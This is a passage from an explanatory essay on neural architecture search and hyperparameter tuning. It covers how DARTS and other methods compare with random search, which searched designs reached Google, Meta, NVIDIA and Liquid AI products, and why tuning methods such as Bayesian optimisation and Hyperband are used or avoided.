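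The single training step is another approximation. The search scores operations by how much they help a half-trained network, and these may not be the ones that help most after full training. The mixture also takes a lot of memory, since every operation is present on every connection. Liu and colleagues therefore searched with a network of 8 cells and then built the final one with 20, although the best cell for a shallow network may not be the best for a deep one. When they searched with 20 cells, the error was 2.88%, no better than before. But they had to make that network much narrower to fit it into memory, so the test doesn't show whether depth matters.

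Liu and colleagues retrained the NASNet and AmoebaNet cells with their own training recipe, which allows a fairer comparison than the original papers do:

| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.12% |
| ENAS, repeated eight times | 4 | 2.91% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random search, 24 designs | 4 | 3.29% |

On these figures, the AmoebaNet-A search used nearly 800 times as much compute as a random search and reduced the error by less than 0.2 points. A different AmoebaNet, found by searching a larger space, had a considerably lower published error of 2.55%. The searches that used more compute look stronger on ImageNet, where the small DARTS network made slightly more errors than NASNet's.

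The DARTS search used less than three times the 1.5 GPU-days needed to train its final network. So from 2018 the price of computing was no longer much of a reason for a large company to avoid architecture search, at least for networks this small. But the published figures often cover only one run of a search that needs several, and they exclude the time researchers spent tuning the search.

### How much better than random?

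ENAS and DARTS both beat random search in their inventors' tests, but those tests tried so few random designs that random search had little chance of finding a good one. For ENAS, Pham and colleagues compared their image cells with a single random pair of cells. Liu and colleagues tried 24 random designs for images and 8 for text when they tested DARTS.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, with the same search spaces and final training. They tested two versions of random search. The first stops training unpromising networks early. Every random design gets one pass through the data, the best quarter get four times as much training, and so on. This let them try over 700 designs for images and over 300 for text. The second trains shared weights on randomly chosen paths, then uses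 those weights to score thousands of random designs. They also reran DARTS.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, new run | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |

DARTS beat the better random method by 0.07 percentage points on images, or 7 of the 10,000 test images, and was slightly behind on text. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with shared weights, its image error varied from 2.85% to 3.00%, and its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. Runs of this one method differed by as much as most of the methods differed from each other. Li and Talwalkar had tuned the random method over several rounds, which may have made it look slightly better than it is, but designers of new methods do the same.

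Sharing weights improved random search on images, but the sophisticated strategy for choosing the next design added little. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Their own experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars, which helps explain why few researchers had repeated each other's searches.

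In another 2019 study, Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues examined the search phase of ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO. According to *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019), Yu and colleagues found that experts had designed the three search spaces so well that any randomly selected architecture performed very well. The Yang paper then tested eight methods on five image datasets.

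For each method and set of images, Yang and colleagues ran the search eight times and drew eight random designs from the same search space. They trained all 16 networks with the same recipe and compared the average accuracy of the two groups. The searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers had used to develop most of the methods, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points.

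The training recipe mattered much more than the architecture. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs from the DARTS search space and trained them with several recipes, from a plain one to one with all the popular tricks. Accuracy differed by over 3 points between the two extremes. With the best recipe, one of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, only a quarter of a point below the record at the time. Part of this gain came from wider networks and longer training, which require more computing. But a company can apply a better recipe to any network it already has, without an architecture search.

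Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their errors ranged from 2.44% to 3.82%, with an average of 2.97% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The published DARTS result of 2.76% is within one standard deviation of that average. Replacing the usual operations with deliberately poor ones changed the average by only 0.18 points, so the human-designed layout of the cells probably accounted for most of the accuracy.

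With designs this similar, even the ranking is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, the rank correlation between the two runs was 0.48, meaning about a quarter of all pairs swapped places. Changing the number of cells had a similar effect, and some designs moved as many as 18 places. This is a serious problem for DARTS, which chooses a cell in a shallow network for use in a deep one.

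These results are strong evidence against the low-compute methods on small images, but weaker evidence against architecture search in general. Yang and colleagues included only methods that needed less than four GPU-days. Google's large searches beat random search under controlled conditions, and NASNet's advantage on ImageNet was larger than the differences in these results. But that advantage reflected both the search and the work of the people who designed its search space.

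### Better tests and later methods

Defenders of architecture search accept that random search is a demanding test, but they don't accept that it is as good as other search methods. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, a 2020 survey, says that random search can find any good design with enough computing power, but evolutionary and weight-sharing searches have proved more efficient. A random sample is also less likely to contain a good design when the search space is larger and has fewer good designs.

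*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) proposes a fairer comparison. It uses a series of increasingly difficult search spaces, and compares the searched network with random ones that run at almost the same speed. One search takes about as much compute as trying 15 to 30 random networks, so it is worthwhile only if the network it finds beats the best of that group. Yang and colleagues instead compared searched networks with the average random one.

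Researchers also built benchmarks that allow such comparisons with much less computing. The first, NAS-Bench-101, is a table of 423,624 image architectures that its creators had already trained. A search program can look up a network's accuracy instead of training the network, so researchers can run a strategy hundreds of times and check whether its advantage is real. Everyone who uses the table also relies on the same training recipe. But the table covers only one search space, which its creators modelled on successful hand-designed networks.

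Later methods addressed weaknesses of DARTS. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) starts with a shallow network and all the operations, then removes the weakest operations in stages and uses the freed memory to add cells, until the search network is nearly as deep as the final one. Of the eight methods Yang and colleagues tested, only this one beat the random average on all five sets of images, by 0.2% to 1.2%. This is decent evidence that better search strategies can help, though not by much in these search spaces.

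White and colleagues are more positive in their survey, saying that architecture search has already outperformed the best human designs on many tasks and that specialised methods are often much more efficient than general-purpose tuning. They also say it has spread from photographs to speech recognition, protein folding and weather prediction. Fields like these may have more room for improvement, because experts have spent less time perfecting networks for them. But beating a human design doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search.

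Recent work has begun to automate the design of the search space too. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), language models propose the architectures but still have to assemble them from predefined parts. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an AI planner writes the search space itself, as 10 to 20 slots with 4 to 8 alternatives for each. The search then evaluates at most 160 networks, compared with NASNet's 20,000. If the critics of the earlier methods are right, automating the design of the search space is more valuable than automating the search.

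## Which searched architectures reached products and which did not

NASNet was more accurate than the best hand-designed phone networks, but it was slow. It took 183 milliseconds (ms) to classify an image on Google's Pixel 1 phone, according to *MnasNet* (2018). MobileNetV1, which Google's engineers had designed by hand, took 113 ms despite doing slightly more arithmetic. Because speed matters in a product, Google measured it directly in its next searches.

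### Searching for phone networks

MnasNet kept NASNet's controller but ran every candidate on a real phone. The controller's reward was:

$$\text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

Here $\text{ACC}(m)$ is the accuracy of candidate $m$, $\text{LAT}(m)$ is its latency, or time per image, and $T$ is the target latency of 75 ms. The exponent determines how much accuracy must rise to offset an increase in latency. Google's researchers had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually makes it about 5% more accurate (70% becomes 73.5%, for example). They chose −0.07 so that this tradeoff leaves the reward unchanged, and a design scores higher only if it improves on the tradeoff. NASNet, with 74.0% accuracy at 183 ms, scores 0.695. MobileNetV2, the hand-designed successor to MobileNetV1, scores 0.720 because it reaches 72.0% at exactly the 75 ms target.

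The search covered variations on MobileNetV2. The controller could add or remove one layer in each block, make layers up to 25% wider or narrower, and choose a different type of layer for each part of the network. It tried about 8,000 candidates in 4.5 days on 64 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The best one for the target latency scored 75.2% at 78 ms, 3.2 points more than MobileNetV2 at nearly the same speed. Some of the gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, a recent hand-designed component that MobileNetV2 lacked. The search still reached 74.5% without that component as an option.

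*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes how Google turned this design into its next standard phone network. The team took the MnasNet design as its starting point for the larger of two models. A program called NetAdapt then trimmed the layers little by little, and engineers redesigned the first and last layers by hand. The team timed all three generations on a Pixel 1:

| Network | How Google designed it | ImageNet accuracy | Latency |
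|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | By hand | 72.0% | 64 ms |
| MnasNet-A1 | By search | 75.2% | 71 ms |
| MobileNetV3-Large | By search, then by hand | 75.2% | 51 ms |

The search accounts for the gain in accuracy, but people contributed much of the gain in speed through two changes outside the search space. Redesigning the last layers saved 7 ms, and halving the number of filters in the first layer saved another 2 ms.

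Facebook's search in *FBNet* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) took 216 GPU-hours, which Wu and colleagues estimate is 420 times less than MnasNet's. It used a mixture of operations, as DARTS does, and added latency to the loss. This method needs a latency that changes smoothly with the mixture, which timing each candidate on a phone can't provide. Wu and colleagues therefore timed a few hundred operations once and estimated a network's latency by adding up the times for its layers. This works on many phone processors because they run one operation after another. The search found a network that reached 74.1% accuracy at 23.1 ms on a Samsung S8, 1.5 times as fast as a version of MobileNetV2 with similar accuracy. Facebook released the FBNet models as open source, but that doesn't establish that its own apps used them.

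A network that runs fast on one chip may be slow on another. Wu and colleagues searched for separate networks for the iPhone X and a Samsung phone. On the iPhone X, the network found for that phone ran 1.4 times as fast as the one found for the Samsung. Each new chip may therefore need a new design, which gives companies a reason to keep searching.

Google searched again for its later phones. For the AI chip in the Pixel 4, engineers removed squeeze-and-excitation from the search space because it ran badly on that chip. *Introducing the Next Generation of On-Device Vision Models* (Howard and Gupta, 2019) reports that the new network used less than half the power of a simplified MobileNetV3 with comparable accuracy. The new network did worse than MobileNetV3 on an ordinary phone processor.

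The clearest case of adoption on phones is the Pixel 6. *Improved On-Device ML on Pixel 6, with Neural Architecture Search* (Gupta and White, 2021) reports that many of the phone's camera features depend on a face detector that Google found by search. Google searched for the most accurate network within a fixed energy limit. The resulting design matched the accuracy of a heavily optimised earlier model while using about 70% of the energy. Savings like this benefit customers by extending battery life.

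In *Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search*, Chu, Arikan and colleagues (2021) point out that an app that uses a different network for each chip can't easily guarantee consistent results across phones. They therefore searched for a single design that could run on several kinds of chip.

### Google's and Meta's data centres

Google's best-known searched network for larger computers was EfficientNet (Tan and Le, 2019). Tan and Le used MnasNet's search space and a similar reward, but counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring latency because they weren't targeting a particular device. They searched only for the smallest network in the family, which scored 77.1% on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a widely used hand-designed network, scored 76.0% with more than ten times as much arithmetic.

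Tan and Le thought searching for large networks directly would take too much computation, so they enlarged the small one by a rule. Each time the amount of arithmetic doubles, the network becomes 20% deeper and 10% wider, and the height and width of the image grow by 15%. The largest version matched the accuracy of the best existing network, 84.3%, and ran 6.1 times as fast. The rule also improved hand-designed MobileNets and ResNets, so the search accounts for only part of the result.

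The amount of arithmetic a network does turned out to be a poor predictor of its speed on data-centre chips. These chips can multiply large matrices very quickly, but much of the chip sits idle if the network's operations have the wrong shape. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Datacenter ML Accelerators* (Li and Jouppi, 2022) describes a new search that used measured speed and building blocks suited to the chips. The resulting family, EfficientNet-X, does about twice as much arithmetic as EfficientNet but runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

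EfficientNet-X's advantage over EfficientNet grew as the chips improved. One of Google's newer chips had up to three times the peak speed of an older one, but EfficientNet ran only 1.3 times as fast on it, while EfficientNet-X ran 2.6 times as fast. A company that runs badly matched networks on new chips can waste most of the added speed it paid for. Li and Jouppi report that Google put EfficientNet-X and the search method into production, with efficiency gains of up to about 40% in internal vision projects.

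Google then applied hardware-aware search to recommendation models, which help choose advertisements, search results and YouTube videos. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that such models accounted for about 24% of training on Google's TPU v4 chips in October 2022. The chip has one kind of processor for looking up entries in huge tables and another for matrix arithmetic. In one production model, the lookup processors were idle about a quarter of the time because the arithmetic took longer. The search changed the sizes of the tables and layers until both kinds of processor finished at nearly the same time, which made training steps more than 10% faster.

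Engineers had already optimised this model by hand and with an ordinary architecture search, so it was a strong baseline. Jouppi and colleagues say that a similar gain would historically have taken more than ten experts about half a year. If every recommendation model gained 10%, Google could free about 2% of its TPU v4 training capacity. In the earlier formula, $g$ is modest but $D$ is very large, and the search also reduces staff costs.

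*Hyperscale Hardware Optimized Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes Google's broader system, which shares weights between candidates and covers both vision and recommendation models. The paper reports performance gains of 22 to 56% and energy savings of 17 to 25% in production, with the same or better quality. These are the strongest published figures for the commercial value of architecture search, but they come from the people who built the system, and some of the gain comes from engineers writing search spaces suited to the hardware.

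Meta has tested searched architectures for the models that rank posts and advertisements. *Rankitect* (2023) reports that hundreds to thousands of engineers had spent years improving the existing models and might improve them again before a search finished. When Meta's search software, also called Rankitect, used a search space that engineers had designed, it found better models than the engineers had. These models also did well in an online A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others get the old one.

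*AutoML for Large Capacity Modeling of Meta's Ranking Systems* (2023) describes a search that could try only about 100 candidates because it had to fit the company's production schedule. The search found models with up to 0.09% lower prediction loss, or models that handled up to 25% more queries per second. A 25% gain would let Meta serve the same traffic with a fifth fewer machines. Another searched model, which predicted clicks on Instagram, had a loss up to 0.36% below the production model's. Meta chose it for a large A/B test, where the gain was statistically significant. Meta's researchers say these results sped up the adoption of AutoML in its ranking systems. A successful A/B test is strong evidence of commercial interest, but a company can still decide not to launch the model.

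### The Evolved Transformer

Nearly all language models are based on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search that began with copies of the Transformer. They called the result the Evolved Transformer and reported that it translated better than the original at the same size.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested the Evolved Transformer and dozens of other proposed changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. They used the same training settings for every model and gave each about as many parameters or as much computation as the original Transformer.

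| Measure | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in trillions of operations | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Loss after training (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| XSum, a test of summarising | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| English-to-German translation | 26.62 | 26.58 |

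The Evolved Transformer did 11% less arithmetic than the Transformer but completed 12% fewer steps per second. It did better on two tests, tied on translation, and did much worse on summarising. A company already using the Transformer would have had little reason to switch.

Most of the other Transformer changes that Narang and colleagues tested did no better. Most of the useful ones were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. They concluded that improvements to the Transformer often don't carry over to other code and tasks.

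Each design might need its own training settings. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the variant's first result, and none matched the original Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code Narang's team had written for them, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Different settings might still have helped the Evolved Transformer, but an improvement that needs extra tuning is worth less to a company because the company has to pay for the tuning.

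*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer changes. Only two were clearly better than the baseline in models with 1.2 billion parameters, after a correction for the number of comparisons. With one of those two, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Most of the changes in these studies came from people rather than searches, but a searched design can also look good in a small experiment and then ruin an expensive training run.

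One product of automated search, Swish, did reach language models. It is an activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. Google researchers presented it in 2017 in *Searching for activation functions*, although *Searching for MobileNetV3* also credits two other papers with the idea. In Narang and colleagues' test, Swish alone had a slightly higher loss after training than the standard function but did better on three of the four tasks. Combined with a gate, which multiplies it by a second signal, it had the lowest loss of any activation function tested, 1.789. This combination, SwiGLU, is used in recent models such as those in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). But a gate with GELU, a hand-designed function, reached 1.792, so the gate accounted for nearly all of the gain.

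### The dispute over what the search cost

The Evolved Transformer is also famous for a mistaken estimate of the carbon emissions from its search, which Emma Strubell and colleagues published in a 2019 paper on the energy used by natural language processing research. The paper attracted dramatic headlines and over 2,300 citations.

Google later published a correction by David Patterson and colleagues, and repeated the argument in a 2023 keynote at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, titled *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*. According to the keynote, Strubell's team had assumed a different chip from the one Google used, and an average American data centre instead of Google's own. Those assumptions alone made the estimate about five times too high. The team had also assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it had used small proxies.

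The errors from overlooking shortcuts and misjudging hardware multiply. Primer, a later search by So's group, for example, stopped weak candidates early and used 7 hours of training as a proxy for 24, which together reduced the computing by a factor of 21. Someone who overlooked those shortcuts and also made a fivefold error about the hardware would overestimate the cost about a hundredfold. Google has an interest in a low figure, but it also knows which chips it used. Estimating the cost of a search requires knowing the number of candidates, how long each one trained, the size of the proxy and the actual hardware.

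*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000, on 200 TPU chips. A single run of the paper's own search, a version of DARTS, cost about $1,250 and found a design that did slightly better in three out of four comparisons. Even $150,000 would be trivial for a large company if the design made every later language model cheaper to train. But the Evolved Transformer trained more slowly in Narang and colleagues' test, so there were no savings to offset the cost of the search.

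### Primer's promise of cheaper training

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) tried to reduce training costs with a much more open search. Its search program could rewrite the Transformer's code using basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. This freedom made good designs rare, and 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's failed within five minutes of training. The search therefore began with copies of the Transformer and changed them step by step.

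The search scored each candidate by the perplexity it reached with a fixed amount of computing. A change that slowed each training step could still improve the score if the model learned enough more per step. The search tried about 25,000 candidates at roughly 1.1 TPU-hours each, or about 27,500 TPU-hours in total.

Two changes produced most of Primer's improvement. Primer squares the output of ReLU, the standard activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It also adds a small convolution to its attention layers to mix information from neighbouring words. At 500 million parameters, a standard Transformer, T5, needed 4.2 times as much computing as Primer to reach the same quality. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer used a third as much computing as the Transformer and did about as well on tests that give the model one worked example.

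So and colleagues tested Primer in three codebases without retuning it, and the savings held. This answers Narang and colleagues' criticism well, although Primer's inventors ran the tests. If Primer really cuts training compute by two thirds, the search saves as much computing as it used once a company applies Primer to training that would otherwise take about 41,000 TPU-hours. Some of the paper's experiments used up to 100,000 hours on comparable chips.

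The cost of the search therefore can't explain why Primer as a whole failed to replace the Transformer. A company planning a model the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, would have had to rely on results from models about a hundred times smaller. The savings grew with scale in the experiments by So and colleagues, but only a very expensive training run could confirm that trend at GPT-3's size.

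### Searching for a smaller copy of a trained model

Architecture search has returned to language models in a more cautious form. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, starts with an already trained model. *Puzzle* (2024) searches for a more efficient version of this parent model within set limits on speed and memory, and can choose a different kind of block for each layer. NVIDIA then trains the smaller model to imitate the parent, a process known as distillation. This took 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than training a large model from scratch.

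NVIDIA sets the limits to suit particular hardware. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it required a model that responded 1.5 times as fast and fitted on one server with eight H100 chips. It optimised a version of the smallest Llama 3.1 for a gaming card, the RTX 4090. It also used a simpler form of Puzzle, with the same block in every layer, to fit its own 56-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 while handling a million tokens of text. Nemotron-51B, another Puzzle model, kept over 96% of its parent's accuracy on texts of 16,000 tokens, although it was trained on nothing longer than 8,000.

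NVIDIA also bought Deci, a start-up that specialised in architecture search, in 2024, and has continued to use search since then. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model, released in October 2026, for computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The search started from a parent model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are used for any one token, and reduced these to 74 billion and 9 billion. NVIDIA calculated the target size from the available memory, the length of text and the number of simultaneous users, then compressed the weights to about two bits each. At exactly two bits, the parent's weights would fill 30 gigabytes and the smaller model's would fill 18.5.

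This search trains the architecture and the weights together. A small component called a router selects which parts of the parent to keep. The router's loss increases if the smaller model imitates the parent badly or exceeds the size limit, while the loss for the model's own weights measures only the imitation.

NVIDIA seems to rely less on search for the basic structure of its models. Its overview of the previous generation, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), attributes the models' speed to a combination of Transformer layers, Mamba layers (which process long texts with less memory) and specialised sub-networks called experts, and doesn't mention a search. NVIDIA appears to use search to fit an existing model to a particular machine, after people have chosen the main components.

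Yuxian Gu and colleagues also search after the main training is over, so they call their method for the Jet-Nemotron models (2025) "post neural architecture search". *LLMForge* (2026) returns to MnasNet's idea of hardware-aware search and applies it to language models that run on phones and other small devices.

Liquid AI, a start-up that builds small models, used search to choose their basic structure. The company measured candidates on the kinds of device its customers use, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report*. The candidates could include attention, short convolutions and several newer kinds of layer that had become popular for long texts. The selected design uses short convolutions for most layers and attention for a few, and the newer kinds turned out to be unnecessary. Liquid AI used this design in models with 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and in a larger one with 8.3 billion,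 of which it uses 1.5 billion at a time. Liquid AI released these models as products, but they are much smaller than the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Does serving cost explain adoption?

These cases suggest that companies adopt architecture search when running a model for users is expensive and they can measure the saving. The Pixel 6 face detector, Google's vision models and Liquid AI's small language models fit this pattern. NVIDIA fits it less well, because it gives its models away and other people pay to run many of them. It probably benefits indirectly, since models that run well on its chips help sell those chips.

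Two searches succeeded for reasons other than serving cost. Google's search for the recommendation model reduced training time. Meta's Instagram search improved predictions about what users would click, which can be valuable even if the model costs just as much to run. In these cases, the company gets a large, recurring benefit that it can measure.

Primer is a more difficult counterexample. Training a large language model is very expensive, companies know exactly what they spend on it, and Primer offered a way to cut that cost by two thirds. If a large, measurable cost were enough of an incentive, companies should have adopted the whole design quickly. One difference is that companies could test the successful designs at full size before committing to them. Engineers can time a finished network on a phone in less than a second, Meta can try a ranking model on a fraction of its users, and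 NVIDIA can compare a compressed model with its parent.

Google found a safer way to use search for training large language models. Jouppi and colleagues searched for better ways to divide the work among 512 TPUs and to connect the chips. For GPT-3, the search found an arrangement 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. For another language model, it found one 2.3 times as fast as a novice's. This kind of search doesn't change the model, so the company can measure the gain within minutes, without waiting to find out whether a new architecture has made the model worse.

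## Automated hyperparameter tuning and the turn to scaling rules

Thousands of people at Google and Meta use automated tuning to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate. But automated tuning works by repeating a training run with different settings, and few companies can afford that when a single run costs millions of dollars. For very large models, some companies have turned to rules that predict good settings from experiments on small ones.

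### How a tuner picks the next setting

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting, so five settings with five values each require 3,125 training runs. Random search draws combinations at random. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) found that random search produced neural networks as good as or better than those from grid search, in a small fraction of the computing time.

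Bergstra and Bengio argue that random search works better than grid search because most hyperparameters don't matter much. Suppose a team has time for nine runs and varies two settings, but only the learning rate affects the result. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while random search tests nine different ones.

Random search ignores what it has already found. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to decide what to try next. After a few runs, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of each untried setting and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The tuner then tries the setting with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to its data and fits the model again:

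$$\text{EI}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(\theta) - f^*,\, 0\}\big]$$

Here $f(\theta)$ is the unknown score at setting $\theta$, and $f^*$ is usually the best score so far. Suppose the best classifier so far is 70% accurate. The model predicts with near certainty that setting A would reach 70.5%, so A's expected improvement is 0.5 points. It predicts that setting B is equally likely to reach 66% or 72%. B is worse on average, but a result of 66% would only waste a run and leave the best score at 70%. B's expected improvement is therefore half of 2 points, or 1 point, so the tuner tries B.

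Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this helps. A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference tested tuners on standard machine-learning models, and its organisers published their conclusion as *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021). Some researchers had argued that random search does about as well if it gets twice as many runs. In the tests in *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017), this was true only for problems with more than about 16 settings.

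### Stopping weak runs early

A tuner can also save computing by giving up on bad settings before training ends. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, built on a simple method of this kind called successive halving. It trains many settings briefly, drops the worst and trains the survivors for longer. Despite the name, it often keeps a third in each round rather than half. With 27 settings, and 27 units of training in a full run, the costs are:

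| Round | Settings | Training for each, in units | Cost if every round restarts | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | | 108 | 81 |

Training all 27 settings in full would take 729 units. Successive halving uses 15% of that, or 11% if the program saves each network and continues training from where it stopped. One version of Li and Talwalkar's random architecture search saved computing in the same way.

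Stopping settings early can eliminate one that would have won. A low learning rate, for example, often looks poor early in training and good at the end. Hyperband protects against this by repeating the procedure with fewer settings and longer first rounds. In this example, further repetitions would start with 12 settings for 3 units each, 6 settings for 9 units each, and 4 settings for the full 27. Each repetition uses roughly the same amount of compute.

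Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian tuners on a range of problems. But Hyperband draws its settings at random, so Bayesian optimisation can overtake it in longer searches, as *DEHB* (2021) points out.

Population-based training changes the settings during training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained a group of networks at the same time, each with its own settings. At regular intervals, a network doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one, then changes the settings slightly. This produces a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls over time, and the search takes no longer than one training run if enough chips are available.

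The method's weakness is that it favors quick gains. Cutting the learning rate often improves a network immediately but slows its later progress, so the method may cut it too soon. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that the resulting networks can end up worse than those trained on a good hand-set schedule.

### Routine use at Google and Meta

Golovin and colleagues report that by 2017 Google's internal tuning service, Vizier, was handling all the hyperparameter tuning at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A single research project on recurrent networks used it for millions of training runs. Its early stopping cut the processor time for tuning deep networks by about half, with similar results. Golovin and colleagues also credit Vizier with better models in products used by over a billion people, but don't quantify the gain.

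Use has continued to grow since then. Google Research's *Open Source Vizier* (2023) reports thousands of users and millions of tuned models, and lists Search, Ads and YouTube among the products that benefited. In *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a total of more than 70 million tuned objectives. Not all of these were AI models, as Google has also used Vizier to choose fonts and spacing for web pages, and once to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies.

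Meta's equivalent is Ax, which uses Bayesian optimisation by default. Meta (2025) reports that thousands of its developers use Ax for tasks such as tuning recommendation systems and choosing the data mixture for training generative AI. Researchers also used Ax to find the best tradeoffs between size and performance when they had to fit language models onto the company's first smart glasses.

These figures measure use rather than profit, but developers could have gone back to tuning by hand if the tools weren't worth the trouble. Such heavy use over many years is good evidence that both companies find automated tuning valuable.

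*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-documented gain from a single project. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, before the match against the champion Lee Sedol. The team already had reliable ways to train the networks, so it tuned the settings that AlphaGo used while playing.

The team first tried a grid search over one setting at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games of about 20 minutes each, or 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. Bayesian optimisation needed only 50 games per candidate, because its statistical model allows for the noise in such a small sample.

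An untuned version wins half its games against itself, so any increase above 50% measures the benefit of tuning. In two rounds of development before the match, tuning the search settings raised the win rate to 63.2% and 64.4%. Tuning the formula that sets the thinking time for each move gave a win rate of 66.5% against a version that always took 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues also give 66.5% as the overall effect of tuning the final version before the match.

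The best values were far from those the team had chosen by hand. Many settings also interacted, so the team could not have found the best values by changing one or even two settings at a time.

The tuning also influenced AlphaGo's design. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly by playing out the rest of the game quickly. As the program improved, the tuner gave more and more weight to the network, and the team eventually dropped the quick play-outs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation to tune the successor, AlphaGo Zero, and reused the same settings for AlphaZero.

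### Why many researchers tune by hand

Tuning in published research looks very different from practice at Google and Meta. *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) asked researchers with papers at these two leading conferences how they had run their experiments. Between a third and a half replied. Nearly all of those with experimental papers had tuned their hyperparameters, but almost half of them did it by hand, and most of the others used grid search. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs.

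In a summary of the survey, Varoquaux suggests that the cost of training is the most likely reason researchers used such simple methods. Cost can explain why they tried so few settings, but not why they chose grid search, since random search is just as easy to program and usually finds better settings for the same money.

In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues looked for other reasons by interviewing 20 practitioners and surveying 71. Some interviewees avoided Bayesian optimisation because they didn't understand it well enough. Others didn't want to write the extra code to run it on their computing cluster. Two academics used grid search because reviewers would recognise it, so they wouldn't have to explain it in the paper. One person tuned by hand because they wanted the model's output to be smooth, which was hard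 to express as a score.

Many researchers also tuned by hand to learn about their models. They would guess what a setting did, change it and see whether they were right. This was especially useful with a new type of model, because they could notice mistakes quickly. An automated tuner gives them a good setting but may teach them less about the model.

Manual tuning was the most common method in this survey too, but Bayesian optimisation came second, ahead of grid search. Hasebrook and colleagues asked people which methods they had ever used, while Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked about the methods used for one paper.

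Other studies also found that people rarely automate the whole job. All 16 AutoML users interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* (2021) combined it with manual work. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) says that manual tuning is probably still common and often unreported, partly because researchers who try several ways of preparing their data may not realise that this is tuning.

Setup work largely explains the difference between the companies and the conference papers. A small team at Google built Vizier, and thousands of colleagues can use it with the default options, so $E$ in the earlier formula is spread over millions of models. A researcher who has to install a tuner to choose four settings for one paper does all the setup work for little return.

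### When one run costs millions

Suppose one training run costs $5 million. Fifty trials, a modest number for a Bayesian tuner, would cost $250 million. The successive halving example above needs as much computing as three or four full runs, so it would still cost at least $15 million. If a better setting cut the computing for one run by 2%, it would save $100,000, so any search at full size would cost more than it saved.

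Time is another obstacle, because a Bayesian tuner uses each result to choose the next setting, and a large run can take months. Running many trials at once is faster, but then the tuner has to choose most of them without the others' results.

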